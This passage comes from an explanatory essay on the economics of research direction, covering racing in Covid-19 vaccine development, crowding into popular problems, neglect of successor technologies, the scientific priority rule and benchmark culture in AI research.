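To separate racing from the other causes, Bryan and colleagues built a model of the companies' decisions. Companies arrive one at a time, see how many others are working on vaccines and treatments, and estimate how many more will come. Each then makes a permanent choice based on the likely rewards and its own costs. In the main version, the race ends with the first successful vaccine or treatment.

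The researchers took the speed of each kind of project from the history of drugs for infectious diseases. They could not observe how much companies thought a vaccine was worth, so they inferred it from the companies' choices. If companies still chose vaccines when the work was slower and the competition intense, they must have expected a large reward. By this reasoning, companies valued a vaccine about 41 times as much as a treatment, although the margin of error runs from roughly 11 to 71 times.

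In the model, about 81 of the 347 projects are on vaccines, the same as the real number. The planner would have put 140 there, the 74 percent increase in the study's headline result. When Bryan and colleagues assume that companies receive the full social value of their inventions, the number of vaccine projects rises to 134. Full payment removes underappropriation, so they attribute the remaining gap of six projects to strategic racing.

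Six projects are 10.2 percent of the gap of about 60 between the market and the planner, and underappropriation accounts for the rest. The 10.2 percent is a share of that gap, not the amount by which racing reduced vaccine research. Even after full payment, the planner would want less than 5 percent more vaccine projects.

Bryan and colleagues repeated the analysis under different assumptions. The last column below shows the share of each gap that would remain after full payment.

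| Comparison | Market | Full payment | Planner | Share due to racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines, main estimate | 81 | 134 | 140 | 10% |
| Vaccines, if a second invention keeps half its value | 81 | 127 | 135 | 14% |
| Vaccines, if all projects are 50 percent faster | 81 | 130 | 139 | 15% |
| New drugs instead of repurposed ones | 169 | 188 | 198 | 34% |

Repurposed drugs are existing medicines that companies test against a new disease. Racing accounts for a larger share of the gap in the repurposed-drug comparison mainly because the total gap is smaller. It accounts for about ten projects in that comparison and six to nine in the vaccine comparisons.

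Expectations matter more than any of these changes. In the main estimate, early entrants do not know how crowded the field will become. If they had expected the later rivals from the start, only 108 companies would have worked on vaccines even with full payment, and racing would have reduced the number of vaccine projects by about 33 instead of six. Bryan and colleagues consider it fortunate that many of the most experienced vaccine developers had committed before those rivals arrived. In a field such as AI, where everyone has long expected fierce competition, the larger figure may be the better guide.

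The size of the whole gap depends heavily on the assumption that a medicine is worth 2.7 times as much to society as its maker earns from it. Bryan and colleagues take this figure from a rough estimate by the economist Michael Kremer. If companies already captured the full value, the planner would want fewer than one extra vaccine project. For a pandemic vaccine, 2.7 may well be too low, because a vaccine also protects people who never receive it and lets businesses reopen. The 2020 draft cites an estimate of about $3 trillion for the social value of an ideal vaccine programme.

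The estimates also differ from the theory in why companies choose the quicker project. In the example of the vaccine and the drug, the drug was tempting because its speed outweighed its lower value. In the Covid-19 estimates, a treatment is only about 1.4 times as fast as a vaccine and worth a fortieth as much, so no company would choose it on speed and value alone. Companies choose treatments in this model because many of them find vaccines much more expensive to work on. Rivals push them further toward treatments by reducing each company's chance of winning the vaccine prize while its costs stay the same. A company that chooses a treatment also ignores that its success would end the race for the vaccine.

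The figure of six projects is thus an estimate from a model that assumes companies think about their rivals. Bryan and colleagues tested this assumption with a version in which every company behaves as if it had no competitors. That version fits the data less well, with an average squared error 2.6 times as large. This is reasonable evidence that companies anticipated competition, but it does not confirm how many vaccine projects were lost as a result. Bryan and colleagues advise caution because they know that several of their assumptions are false, including the assumption that a successful treatment would have made vaccines worthless.

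### Short-termism without a race

Companies can neglect slow projects even when they have no rivals. Budish, Roin and Williams studied clinical trials of cancer drugs in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015). Trials in patients with advanced cancer tend to be short, because researchers can soon see whether a drug prolongs life. Trials in early-stage cancer take much longer, and prevention trials longer still. As Bryan and colleagues summarise the finding, there is too little research on diseases that require long trials, because less of the patent is left when the drug reaches the market.

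Suppose two drugs would each bring benefits of 1 a year forever, but one needs five years of trials and the other fifteen. At a discount rate of 3 percent, society values the quick drug at about 1.3 times as much as the slow one, because it arrives ten years earlier. A company that discounts at 10 percent would value the quick drug at 2.6 times as much, even if its patent never expired. If patents last twenty years from the start of the trials, the company gets fifteen years of sales from the quick drug and five from the slow one, so it values the quick drug at 5.2 times as much.

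The company would therefore choose the slow drug only if it were more than five times as useful each year, although society would want it at 1.3 times. Impatience causes part of the difference, and the patent term causes the rest. The patent term's effect is a form of underappropriation, since the company keeps a smaller share of the value of a drug that takes longer to test.

Some companies also avoid ambitious work because modest work pays too well. Of 431 new drugs that American regulators approved between 1990 and 2004, 58 percent resembled existing treatments. In *Reaching for Mediocrity*, Le and Sukhatme (2018) offer an explanation that does not depend on racing. Insurers and regulators find it difficult to refuse a new drug once it exists, so its maker earns a substantial reward even if the drug is barely better than the old one.

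Suppose a safe project has an 80 percent chance of producing a drug worth 30, and a risky one has a 30 percent chance of producing a drug worth 100. The risky project is better for society because its expected value is 30, compared with 24 for the safe one. If any successful drug also brings its maker a bonus of 20, a lone company expects 40 from the safe project and 36 from the risky one, so it chooses the safe one.

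If there is a competitor and both companies choose the safe project, they will often have to share the market, and each expects only 30.4. A company that chooses the risky project still expects 36, because its drug, if it works, will beat the other one. Both companies therefore choose the risky project. Competition corrects the problem here, although it caused the problem in the race between the vaccine and the drug.

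### Telling the causes apart

The most useful test is to compare what a company does when it has no rivals with what it does when it has rivals. Paying inventors more is also a useful test, because racing can persist even when inventors receive the full value of their work.

| Cause of the rush | A lone company | Adding rivals | Paying the full social value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic racing | Chooses well | Makes the choice worse | Does not cure it |
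| Underappropriation, including short patents | Chooses badly | May help or harm | Cures it |
| Companies more impatient than society | Chooses badly | Is not needed for the problem | Does not cure it |
| A bonus for any successful product | Chooses badly | Can improve the choice | Cures it |

Researchers can seldom run this experiment, but they can look for situations that resemble it. If only one team has the equipment for a certain kind of work and that team still avoids slow projects, racing is probably not the reason. If several teams drop slow projects soon after a well-funded competitor appears, racing becomes a more likely explanation, provided nothing else changed at the same time. The pandemic declaration did not meet this last condition, because it changed the likely rewards and the kinds of companies entering as well as the number of rivals.

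Joint ventures offer another test. Rivals who agree to share their results no longer need to beat each other, so if racing had pushed them into quick projects, they should move towards slower ones. Sanofi and GlaxoSmithKline, which normally compete, agreed in April 2020 to develop a Covid-19 vaccine together. One agreement proves little, but in a field with many of them, researchers could compare the partners' projects with those of similar companies that stayed apart.

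The people who abandoned a project can also explain why. Founders who feared losing to a cruder product were responding to a race. Those who could not have charged enough for the finished invention, or whose investors wanted their money back in three years, would have had the same problem without competitors. Their answers are most useful if someone recorded them at the time, because people may later remember a losing project as one that was never promising.

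Some causes are also more plausible in one industry than another. Bryan and Williams find that patents strongly affect research in pharmaceuticals, chemicals and agriculture, but they find little sign of this in most other industries. The patent term is therefore a good explanation for missing cancer trials but probably not for missing AI research. Someone who finds AI companies passing over slow projects would still have to work out whether the cause is racing, impatient investors or the difficulty of profiting from ideas that others can copy.

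## Checking for crowding in popular areas and neglect of later technologies

Researchers can all choose worthwhile projects and still leave a field with too little variety. They may crowd into the most rewarding problem while nobody attempts a slightly less rewarding one. Or they may all improve the current technology and neglect its likely successor. Either can happen even if nobody favors quick projects.

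### Two researchers and two problems

Hopenhayn and Squintani begin *On the Direction of Innovation* with two researchers and two problems, one worth 3 and the other worth 1. A researcher working alone on either problem has a 3/8 chance of solving it. Two researchers on the same problem have only a 1/2 chance between them, because much of their work overlaps. They are equally likely to win, so each has a 1/4 chance of winning.

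If each researcher has time for a single attempt, society does equally well with both on the better problem, which is worth 1/2 × 3 = 1.50, or with one on each, which is worth 3/8 × 3 + 3/8 × 1 = 1.50. But if one is already working on the better problem, the other would rather join her colleague, because she expects 0.75 from doing so and 0.375 from working on the lesser problem. Half of that 0.75 is taken from the colleague, whose expected reward falls from 1.125 to 0.75.

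Now suppose each has a second attempt. Both will use it on the better problem if that is still open, and on the other one if not.

| First attempt | Value of first attempts | Value of second attempts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on the better problem | 1.50 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| One on each | 1.50 | 1.05 | 2.55 |

Splitting up is now slightly better because it is more likely to leave the better problem for later. That problem is still open after the first attempts with probability 5/8 if one person tried it, and 1/2 if two did. A planner values a good open problem as something to solve next time, so is in less of a hurry to solve it.

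The researchers still crowd into the better problem, because a researcher whose colleague is already working on it expects 1.25 from joining in and 0.90 from taking the other one. If she moved, she would lose 0.35 and her colleague would gain 0.40, so the colleague could pay her 0.37 to move and both would gain. In a field that anyone can enter, though, a third researcher could take her place and the payment would be wasted. Hopenhayn and Squintani trace the failure to the fact that nobody owns the problem, since a patent gives a right only to a solution.

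### Why the last person to join adds so little

When there are many researchers, they keep joining the most rewarding area until it is no more rewarding than the others. Each researcher then expects about the same reward in any area, but what she adds to society can differ enormously from one area to another.

Suppose thirteen researchers can work on three problems, worth 100, 25 and 16. Each researcher would need ten years on average to solve any one of the problems alone. The discount rate is 10 percent a year, and researchers stay with the problem they choose. The present value of a problem with *m* researchers is then *m*/(*m* + 1) of its full value, and they share that equally.

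| Value of the problem | Researchers in a race | What each expects | What the last one adds | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 8.33 | 0.76 | 8 |
| 25 | 2 | 8.33 | 4.17 | 3 |
| 16 | 0 | 8.00 for the first to join | 8.00 for the first to join | 2 |

The eleventh researcher on the largest problem adds only 0.76, because the other ten would probably have solved it nearly as soon without her. She would add 8 on the neglected problem, but moving there would lower her own expected reward from 8.33 to 8, so she stays. The race produces a total value of 108.3, compared with 118.3 under the planner's choice.

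Hopenhayn and Squintani prove that this pattern holds generally in standard models of patent races. Areas with returns above some level get too many researchers, areas below it get too few, and some problems that the planner would pursue get nobody. The proof requires crowding to become more severe as an area fills up. If a 10 percent increase in researchers always raised the chance of discovery by the same percentage, the race would allocate people correctly. That cannot continue indefinitely, because the chance cannot exceed 100 percent.

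The losses in this version are moderate. Hopenhayn and Squintani calculate them for a Pareto distribution, in which a few problems are worth far more than the rest. At worst, the planner's choice is worth about 20 percent more than what the market produces. If all the problems are worth nearly the same, the gap almost disappears.

A hot area does not necessarily contain the most important problems, because expected return depends on how easy and cheap a problem is to solve as well as on the value of the solution. If several problems are equally valuable, too many people will work on the easy ones. The model is therefore as consistent with a crowd of researchers making small improvements to a popular product as with a crowd pursuing a famous breakthrough.

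### The cost of moving on

The losses can be much larger when new problems keep arriving and moving to them is costly. Suppose it costs 1 to move a researcher to a new problem, and the least valuable problem that anyone works on is worth 10. Researchers will join a problem worth 30 until there are 20 of them. When one of them solves it, all 20 have to move, which costs 20 and leaves society with a net gain of 10, no more than it gets from the least valuable problem.

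Lowering the cost of moving does not help, because more people then join the problem. If moving costs 0.1 per person, 200 people join, and moving them still costs 20. The planner would instead put fewer people on each good problem and keep more such problems open at once. In the long run the planner and the market solve the same number of good problems a year, because both are limited by how fast researchers can work, but the planner moves fewer people each time.

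In a footnote, Hopenhayn and Squintani make a rough estimate of the loss. They assume that values are lognormally distributed, with a spread consistent with earlier estimates of patent values. If moving to a new problem costs 1 million, the market achieves about 28 percent of the value of the planner's choice. As the cost approaches zero, the figure falls to about 17 percent.

These percentages are sensitive to the model's assumptions. The 17 percent is the value of the least valuable problem anyone works on, divided by the average value of all the problems people work on. With this distribution, it implies that researchers take on roughly the more valuable half of new problems. The figure would be about 4 percent if there were enough researchers to take on nine-tenths of new problems, and about 38 percent if they could take on only the most valuable tenth. The calculation also assumes that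 200 people solve a problem 200 times as fast as one person. Hopenhayn and Squintani acknowledge that the loss disappears if moving costs exactly nothing.

Such figures are not suitable for a real field. The mechanism is more useful because it gives a reason to measure what researchers abandon when somebody else wins, such as specialised equipment, half-finished work and skills they no longer need. Hopenhayn and Squintani also note that their model leaves out the possibility that solving good problems tends to produce new ones, which might make the loss smaller.

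### Crowding among approaches to one disease

Hopenhayn and Squintani consider research on separate problems, where solving one does not reduce the value of solving another. When researchers choose among approaches to the same problem, crowding does additional harm, because everyone who chose the popular approach fails together if it is a dead end.

In *If You Had One Shot* (2025), Arora, Hasan and Miles argue that this kind of crowding depends on how many attempts each firm can make. Suppose one approach to a disease has a 60 percent chance of being sound, another has a 50 percent chance, and each attempt at a sound approach has a 50 percent chance of working. A firm with two attempts should try each approach once, which gives it a 47.5 percent chance of at least one success, compared with 45 percent if it tries the first approach twice. But two firms with one attempt each will both choose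 the first approach, because each then expects 22.5 percent of the prize and would expect only 21.25 percent if it alone switched to the second.

Arora and colleagues tested the idea on 49,866 early-stage drug projects that 3,845 firms ran between 1996 and 2023. They grouped the projects into 241 therapeutic classes and measured the diversity of biological targets in each. When firms averaged one more project each, target diversity was 3.4 standard deviations higher. Greater diversity raised the chance that at least one drug in the class would reach human trials, by 20.3 percentage points in one estimate and 25.9 in another, but the average project was less likely to get that far.

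The researchers adjusted for the number of targets, firms and projects and for the age of the firms, but other differences between diseases could still explain some of the pattern. For example, firms may run several projects for diseases where many targets look promising. Also, a treatment that reaches human trials is still far from being a proven cure.

Small firms also contribute to variety. Arora and colleagues found that firms with a single project were more likely than the others to try a new target. Larger firms added diversity mainly by working on known but little-studied targets. The comparison holds the total number of experiments constant. A merger may reduce that total, which helps to explain how *The road not taken* could find that mergers reduce variety.

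Alzheimer's disease is their main example of crowding. Nearly 40 percent of the drug projects that firms began between 1998 and 2008 relied on the hypothesis that a protein called beta-amyloid causes the disease, and almost 60 percent on one of two hypotheses. Three approved drugs now target beta-amyloid, but their benefits are very modest, so the concentration looks excessive in hindsight. Whether it was excessive in 1998 depends on how promising the other hypotheses looked then.

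### Technologies that people will need later

Crowding leads researchers to neglect some problems whose solutions would be useful today. Acemoglu's *Diversity and Technological Progress* (2010) considers the neglect of technologies that will become useful only later. Its main example is the car industry, which focused almost all its research on petrol vehicles although many people expected a large future market for alternatives.

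Impatience could explain this neglect, but even patient inventors could neglect an alternative that has no customers yet. By the time it has them, somebody else will probably have improved on today's version. The early inventor then earns nothing, even if the later version depends on her work.

Acemoglu's simplest model has two periods and no discounting. A scientist divides her time between the technology now in use and a possible successor. Suppose her chance of improving either one is proportional to the square root of the time she gives it, and an improvement raises quality by 20 percent. She can sell an improvement to the current technology at once. In the second period, there is a 50 percent chance that the successor replaces the current technology. Other scientists may improve on her work before second-period sales begin, and if they do, she earns nothing more.

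| Chance that others improve on her work | Time she gives the successor | Time the planner would give it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 11.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.2% | 12.1% |
| 1 | 0% | 12.3% |

When the chance of being overtaken is 0.5, a researcher who improves the current technology earns money from it for an average of 1.25 periods. She is sure to earn in the first period and has a one-in-four chance of earning in the second, which requires that the technology stay in use and that nobody overtake her. An improvement to the successor earns money for an average of only 0.25 periods, so the ratio is 5 to 1. Because of the square root, the best division of her time between the current technology and its successor is the square of that ratio, or 25 to 1.

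When the chance of being overtaken rises to 0.9, the averages fall to 1.05 and 0.05 periods. The ratio is then 21 to 1, and she divides her time 441 to 1 in favor of the current technology. Faster progress removes most of her reward for work on the successor but little of her reward for work on the current technology, because she collects most of that before anyone can overtake her.

An improvement keeps its value to society when somebody builds on it. Early work even becomes slightly more valuable when progress is fast, because later inventors start from a higher level. The planner therefore gives the successor a little more time as progress speeds up, while the scientist gives it much less.

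The planner still allocates only about an eighth of the scientist's time to the successor. Neglecting it also does less harm than the difference in time might suggest. Because of the scientist's choice, society loses about 1 percent of the value of the improvements when the chance of being overtaken is 0.5, and about 5 percent when it is 0.9.

In Acemoglu's full model, scientists face this choice indefinitely. They all work on technologies in use, successors fall as far behind as the model allows, and output drops whenever a successor takes over. Moving a few scientists to the successors would raise long-run growth, but the proof holds only if successors take over at least as often as scientists improve the technology in use by one step. Few industries replace their basic technology that often. Moving a larger group could also raise growth, even if takeovers were much rarer, because the group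 might close most of the gap in quality, but Acemoglu's theorem does not cover that case.

The problem is a form of underappropriation and would disappear if every inventor received royalties on all the later work that built on hers. But as Acemoglu points out, companies that developed lasers would then owe money to Einstein and Bohr. He also concedes that it is hard to know what research on alternative vehicles would have yielded, so the history of the car industry illustrates the argument but does not confirm it.

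### Researchers with different tastes and beliefs

A field may keep some variety because its researchers differ from one another. Acemoglu extends the model to scientists who differ in how good they are at working on a successor technology, how confident they are that it will take over, and how much they enjoy working on something unpopular. If these differences are large enough, a minority will work on successors, and growth will rise as long as the minority does not become too large.

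In a fast-moving field, a scientist's tastes can affect how she divides her time much more than her beliefs do. In the two-period model, when the chance of being overtaken is 0.9, even a scientist who is certain that the successor will take over gives it only 1 percent of her time, because she expects somebody else to profit. If she instead thinks the takeover has only an even chance, but a success on the successor would give her personal satisfaction worth about a third of what an improvement earns in one period, she gives it 12.1 percent of her time, the same as the planner.

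A profit-maximising company has a reason to stop a researcher from following her own interests when other work would be more profitable. Acemoglu suggests that this may justify universities and independent laboratories, where researchers have more freedom to choose their work. But the argument depends on their interests being varied. Hopenhayn and Squintani suspect that prizes and academic careers may instead push researchers to compete for a few high-profile breakthroughs.

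### When the neglected technology should have everyone

Too little work on a successor technology does not always mean too little variety. Kortum's (2012) *Comment on "Diversity and Technological Progress"* simplifies Acemoglu's model and assumes that improvements to the successor are easier to make because fewer people have looked for them.

Suppose improvements to the successor are twice as easy to make, the successor has a 10 percent chance of taking over each year, and the discount rate is 5 percent. Suppose also that each product would improve once every five years on average if everyone worked on the technology in use. In Kortum's model, one-eighth of researchers in the market would then work on the successor, while the planner would assign all of them to it. Researchers in the market split between the two technologies because each additional researcher on the successor makes the others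 there more likely to be overtaken, which reduces their rewards. The planner does not care who overtakes whom, and so assigns everyone to the easier work. In both models, the market puts too few researchers on the successor, but in Kortum's it has more variety than the planner would choose.

Kortum also doubts that the fear of being overtaken holds alternatives back. He suspects that electric cars were poor because batteries were poor, and that improving batteries would take a large group of talented people who could learn from one another. In that case, more competitors would, up to a point, attract researchers to the alternative instead of driving them away. The problem would be "lack of a critical mass", although Kortum calls this argument speculative.

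### How the models differ

The models of crowding and neglected successors rest on different assumptions from the model of quick projects that Bryan and colleagues use.

| | Quick projects | Crowding | Neglected successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| If one project succeeds | The other loses value | The others keep their value | The successor still has to wait for its market |
| If twice as many people work on a project | They finish it twice as fast | They finish it less than twice as fast, or moving on afterwards is costly | They improve it twice as fast in the full model |
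| What the inventor receives | The full social value | The full social value | Sales until somebody improves on the invention |
| Number of researchers | Rises with the rewards | Fixed | Fixed |
| The market's mistake | It starts with the less valuable project | It puts too many people in hot areas | It puts too few people on the successor |

Hopenhayn and Squintani make a similar comparison with the model by Bryan and Lemus, in which researchers can switch projects at no cost and never duplicate one another's work. Under those assumptions, Hopenhayn and Squintani write, the tendency to overinvest in the best area "may not arise". If it is best for every researcher to work on the same project, that project can't be overcrowded.

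The models of strategic racing and crowding sometimes predict the same behaviour. In the race between a vaccine and a drug, the drug was the hot area, so either strategic racing or crowding could bring too many companies to it. If the drug were slow enough, the vaccine would be the hot area instead, and only crowding could bring too many companies to it. An excess of companies on a quick project could therefore have either cause, but an excess on the most valuable project is evidence against strategic racing.

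Paying inventors more is a better way to tell these three models apart than looking at a company without rivals. If the payment included the value of what later inventors built on the work, it would correct the neglect of successors but not crowding or racing. Looking at a company without rivals can help to identify racing, but such a company would choose well in all three models, provided it kept the value of any later improvements.

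### Signs to look for

Someone examining a real field will have to rely on less direct evidence.

- **Duplicate results.** These are stronger evidence of crowding if problems with nearly the same expected reward attract nobody, since a planner would accept some duplication on a very valuable problem.
- **What happens after somebody wins.** If the losing groups scrap equipment and retrain their staff, the cost of moving on may be large. If they can use the same tools on the next problem the following week, it probably is not.
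- **Whether the neglected work has customers.** A useful product that could sell today does not fit Acemoglu's explanation. A technology that most experts expect people to need in ten years does.
- **Who profited from earlier successors.** Patent records and company accounts may show whether the pioneers of a technology earned anything once it became popular. If they usually did, fear of being overtaken is a poor explanation for neglect.
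- **Differences between employers.** Acemoglu's model predicts that scientists whose pay does not depend on sales will do more work on successors than company scientists with similar skills and equipment.
- **The size of firms.** If firms with one project choose the favourite approach while firms with several spread out, the pattern fits the account by Arora and colleagues.
- **The response to a newcomer.** When a well-funded group starts work on a neglected approach, other researchers may leave because they expect it to overtake them, or join because they can now learn from it. The second response would support Kortum's idea of a critical mass.
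- **Effects on a better project.** If finishing the popular project would not reduce the demand for something better, strategic racing is not the explanation.

Several of these problems can occur together. In AI, an alternative to the transformer that cannot yet compete for customers might suffer from the problem Acemoglu describes, from lack of a critical mass, or from both. Its supporters would need different help in each case, since better rewards for early inventors would do little for a group too small to make progress.

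## Judging what the race to publish does to researchers' choices

Academic scientists race even when there is nothing to patent, because science has a priority rule. The first person to make a discovery gets most of the credit, even if someone else makes it only a month later. Some people expect this rule to spread scientists across rival approaches, while others expect it to draw them towards problems that are quick to solve and easy to notice. There is good evidence that the rule affects how fast and how carefully scientists work, but much weaker evidence that it affects what they work on.

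### Two opposite predictions

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that ambitious scientists may divide the work better than high-minded ones. Suppose eight laboratories are looking for the cause of a disease. Hypothesis A has a 60 percent chance of being right and hypothesis B a 20 percent chance. If a hypothesis is right, each laboratory working on it is equally likely to prove it first.

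If all eight laboratories tested A, the likelier hypothesis, each would have a 7.5 percent chance of getting the credit. A laboratory that alone switched to B would have a 20 percent chance. Laboratories that want credit therefore switch until six are testing A and two are testing B, when each has a 10 percent chance. This raises the chance that somebody finds the cause from 60 to 80 percent.

Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, uses this kind of reasoning to explain why science has the rule, which seems harsh because it gives almost nothing to a scientist who finishes a close second. He argues that society gains little from a second discovery of the same thing, so rewarding it would attract people who could do more good elsewhere.

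This defence assumes that the second result adds nothing. Suppose instead that testing A takes a year and gives doctors a rough explanation, while testing B takes ten years and gives them a much better one. If journals and prize committees treat the problem as solved once the rough explanation appears, few researchers will start testing B. Under the priority rule, researchers then race strategically for credit rather than profit. Whether the rule helps or harms depends largely on whether a slower success still earns credit for what it adds.

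Splitting credit evenly would remove the reason to hurry, but laboratories would still have an incentive to leave a crowded approach, because six laboratories testing A can each expect a sixth of the credit whether the winner takes it all or they share it. Among protein biologists, the gap between winners and losers is fairly small. The losing teams that Hill and Stein studied were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish than the winners.

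### How unfair credit can help

Researchers may have too little incentive to leave a crowded project. *Mechanisms for (mis)allocating scientific credit* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2011) models researchers who each choose one project. Projects differ in importance and difficulty, and researchers who succeed at the same project share the credit equally. Researchers tend to crowd onto the same projects, for much the same reason as in Hopenhayn and Squintani's model. Surprisingly, allocating credit unfairly can correct this crowding.

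Suppose two researchers can each work on one of two problems. The easier one is worth 10, and anyone who tries it has a 50 percent chance of solving it. The harder one is worth 15, with a 20 percent chance. Society does best with one researcher on each, for an expected value of 8, compared with 7.5 if both work on the easier problem. But if one is already working on the easier problem, the other expects 3.75 from joining and only 3 from trying the harder problem.

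| How the community gives credit | Her expected credit on the easier problem | Her expected credit on the harder problem |
|---|---|---|
| According to importance, in equal shares | 3.75 | 3.00 |
| As if the harder problem were worth 20 | 3.75 | 4.00 |
| All to her colleague if both succeed | 2.50 | 3.00 |

Overrating the harder problem leads her to try it. So does giving her colleague the credit when both solve the easier one. He might get it because he is more famous, a bias sociologists call the Matthew effect. She then gets credit on the easier problem only when he fails, which is also the only time her success there adds anything, so her expected credit on each problem equals what she would add to society.

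Communities may thus benefit from glorifying their hardest problems. According to *The Authorship Dilemma* (2012), they may have to over-reward key challenges to make sure somebody solves them. A dislike of losing can have a similar effect. Carmon, Fosli and Gruver (2018) added a penalty for being scooped to the model and found that it improved the allocation of researchers across projects, because it made crowded projects less attractive.

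These results assume an idealised community whose members know how important and difficult every project is, and somebody would have to set the unfairness at the right level. The model also leaves out time, so it can explain why researchers avoid a hard problem but not why they would prefer a quick one to a slow one.

Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, include time in a model in which scientists can either join a race for a famous problem or continue their ordinary work. In their example, three linguists could try to decode some newly discovered ancient symbols, and the first to succeed gets 20. If their unit of time is a year, Alice, the most capable, would need six months on average working alone and would expect to gain 11 after costs. Bob joins the race because he expects to gain 1. With both racing, decoding the symbols takes only four months on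 average, but Alice's expected gain falls to 6.

Bob's entry has brought the solution forward by two months and reduced the pair's combined gain by 4. That is probably a waste when the problem is deciphering ancient symbols. If they were racing to identify a new virus, society might want Bob to join. It might want Carol to join too, but she stays out because she would expect to lose 0.8. A famous problem can therefore attract too many people or too few, depending on how urgently others need the answer.

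Bergstrom and colleagues also consider what happens when scientists can publish partial results. Publishing an early step lets others build on it, but may also let its author take the easy credit and leave. Suppose a problem has an easy part that takes 2 units of effort and a hard part that takes 5. If only a complete solution earns credit, worth 10 units of effort, a scientist will do both parts. If the credit is split into 6 for the easy part and 4 for the hard one, she will stop after the first, because the second takes more effort than its credit is worth. Sharing results early can therefore delay the solution of a big problem.

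Whoever finishes first also has to convince others that they did. Rubin and Schneider (2021) argue that when several scientists make the same discovery, members of marginalised groups can miss out on credit because of how the community is connected, even if nobody is biased against them. In Kleinberg and Oren's model, such unfairness might usefully lead some people to work on neglected problems, but in practice it might also lead them to leave science.

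### What competition did to protein structures

The best evidence on the priority rule concerns speed and quality. Hill and Stein's main result was that biologists finished promising protein structures sooner than less promising ones, but did them less well. Their measures of promise and quality were unusually good. To measure promise, they predicted each structure's citations from things a biologist would know before starting, such as the type of protein and the number of existing papers about it. For quality, they combined three measures of how good the X-ray data were and how well the proposed structure fitted them. Researchers could not manipulate these quality measures, and a dull protein could score as well as an exciting one.

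Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 4 percentage points (60 percent) more likely to be the object of a race than those at the 10th. But promising proteins might also be harder to work on, which could explain the lower quality of their structures even without racing.

To check this, Hill and Stein looked at structural genomics groups, which receive federal money to work out a wide variety of structures. These groups care less about being first, and only about 20 percent of their structures ever appear in journals, compared with more than 80 percent of other scientists' structures. If difficulty alone explained why more promising projects produced lower-quality structures, the drop in quality should have been just as steep in these groups, but it was less steep. In a survey experiment across several fields, Hill and Stein also varied how competitive a project seemed.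 Scientists who thought the competition was fierce worked faster and did fewer checks.

Later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality, usually by repeating the whole experiment, which cost more than it would have for the first team to slow down. Hill and Stein estimate that the repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, at about $120,000 a structure.

The study gives only a hint of how racing affects the direction of research. Structural genomics groups chose a wider variety of proteins, partly to make other structures easier for later researchers to solve. But their funder had asked them to do this, so university biologists might not have made the same choices if they had simply stopped racing.

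### Smaller samples

*Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, by Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan, presents a model in which hurrying makes research less reliable even though no scientist sets out to be careless. Scientists in the model compete to be first with a statistically significant result. A larger sample makes it easier to detect a real effect but takes longer to collect. Scientists with successful habits have more imitators, so over time the community moves towards smaller samples.

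Significant results from smaller studies are less likely to be correct. Suppose one in five of the ideas that scientists test is true, and they accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when an idea is wrong. A study with 64 people in each of two groups has about an 80 percent chance of detecting a moderate real effect, and 80 percent of significant results are correct. With 20 people in each group, the chance of detection falls to about 34 percent, and only 63 percent of significant results are correct.

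Tiokhin and colleagues found that the damage was smaller when each study required a lot of setup, or when scientists who finished second received more credit. Their model is about speed and quality, since the scientists' main choice is how much evidence to collect. *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* (Tiokhin and Derex, 2019) tested a similar idea in an experiment, where competition led people to gather less information. Neither result shows that scientists would have studied different questions without a race.

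### Attention in large fields

*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) provides better evidence about the direction of research, although it did not study racing. It examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects, and compared years in which a field published few papers with years in which it published many.

Citations were more concentrated in large fields. When electrical engineers published about 10,000 papers a year, the top 1 percent of papers received 8.6 percent of citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1 percent received 16.7 percent. The ranking of the 50 most-cited papers also changed less from year to year in large fields. The correlation between one year's ranking and the next was 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000.

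Chu and Evans also used a measure of disruption, which is positive if later researchers tend to cite a paper without citing the work it drew on. By this measure, 49 percent of papers were disruptive in fields with 1,000 papers a year, compared with 13 percent in fields with 100,000. Chu and Evans suggest that overloaded readers judge new work by how it relates to papers they already know, so researchers tie their work to famous papers and avoid ideas that don't fit easily with them. New ideas may also arrive so quickly that none gets enough attention to spread.

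This could happen without anyone fearing a rival. Chu and Evans acknowledge that they cannot rule out other causes. For example, a young field may try many ideas, find a good one and grow because of it. They did find that a field's size had an effect beyond that of time. But citations are an imperfect guide to what people work on, since a chemist with an unusual project may still cite the standard papers to reassure a reviewer. Longer reference lists would also make papers look less disruptive, because later authors would be more likely to cite a paper and its sources together.

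The study is therefore evidence that new directions get less attention in large fields. To attribute this to the priority rule, one would also have to show that, among fields of the same size and age, attention narrows more where priority matters more.

### Conference deadlines and leaderboards

AI researchers publish much of their work at annual conferences with fixed deadlines. There are several large conferences, so a team that misses one deadline can usually aim for another within months. This should suit projects that a small team can finish in that time. But a deadline may also make people rush a project they would have chosen anyway, as the protein biologists did. It would be useful to compare what researchers submit to conferences with what the same people send to journals that accept papers all year.

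The argument that benchmarks have affected the direction of research is stronger. A benchmark is a task with a set of examples and a score, usually the share of examples a program gets right. A leaderboard ranks programs by that score. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) uses interviews, archives and counts of papers to trace how benchmarks spread through AI and helped deep learning to dominate the field.

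In AI's early decades, American government agencies gave researchers large grants and little supervision. By the mid-1980s, the agencies were disappointed with the results. In 1985, Allen Sears, a manager at the defence research agency DARPA, proposed a competition to build programs that transcribe speech. The team with the most accurate program would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. Similar competitions spread to other areas of AI, and eventually a record score became almost a requirement for publication in the main venues.

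Koch and Peterson argue that judging methods by their scores favoured deep learning, because a larger network with more data reliably scored higher. Other methods had advantages that the scores did not measure, such as being easier to explain. Researchers once often published learning curves, which plot a program's accuracy against the number of examples it has seen, so a method that needed little data could look good. Tables that report only accuracy have largely replaced these curves.

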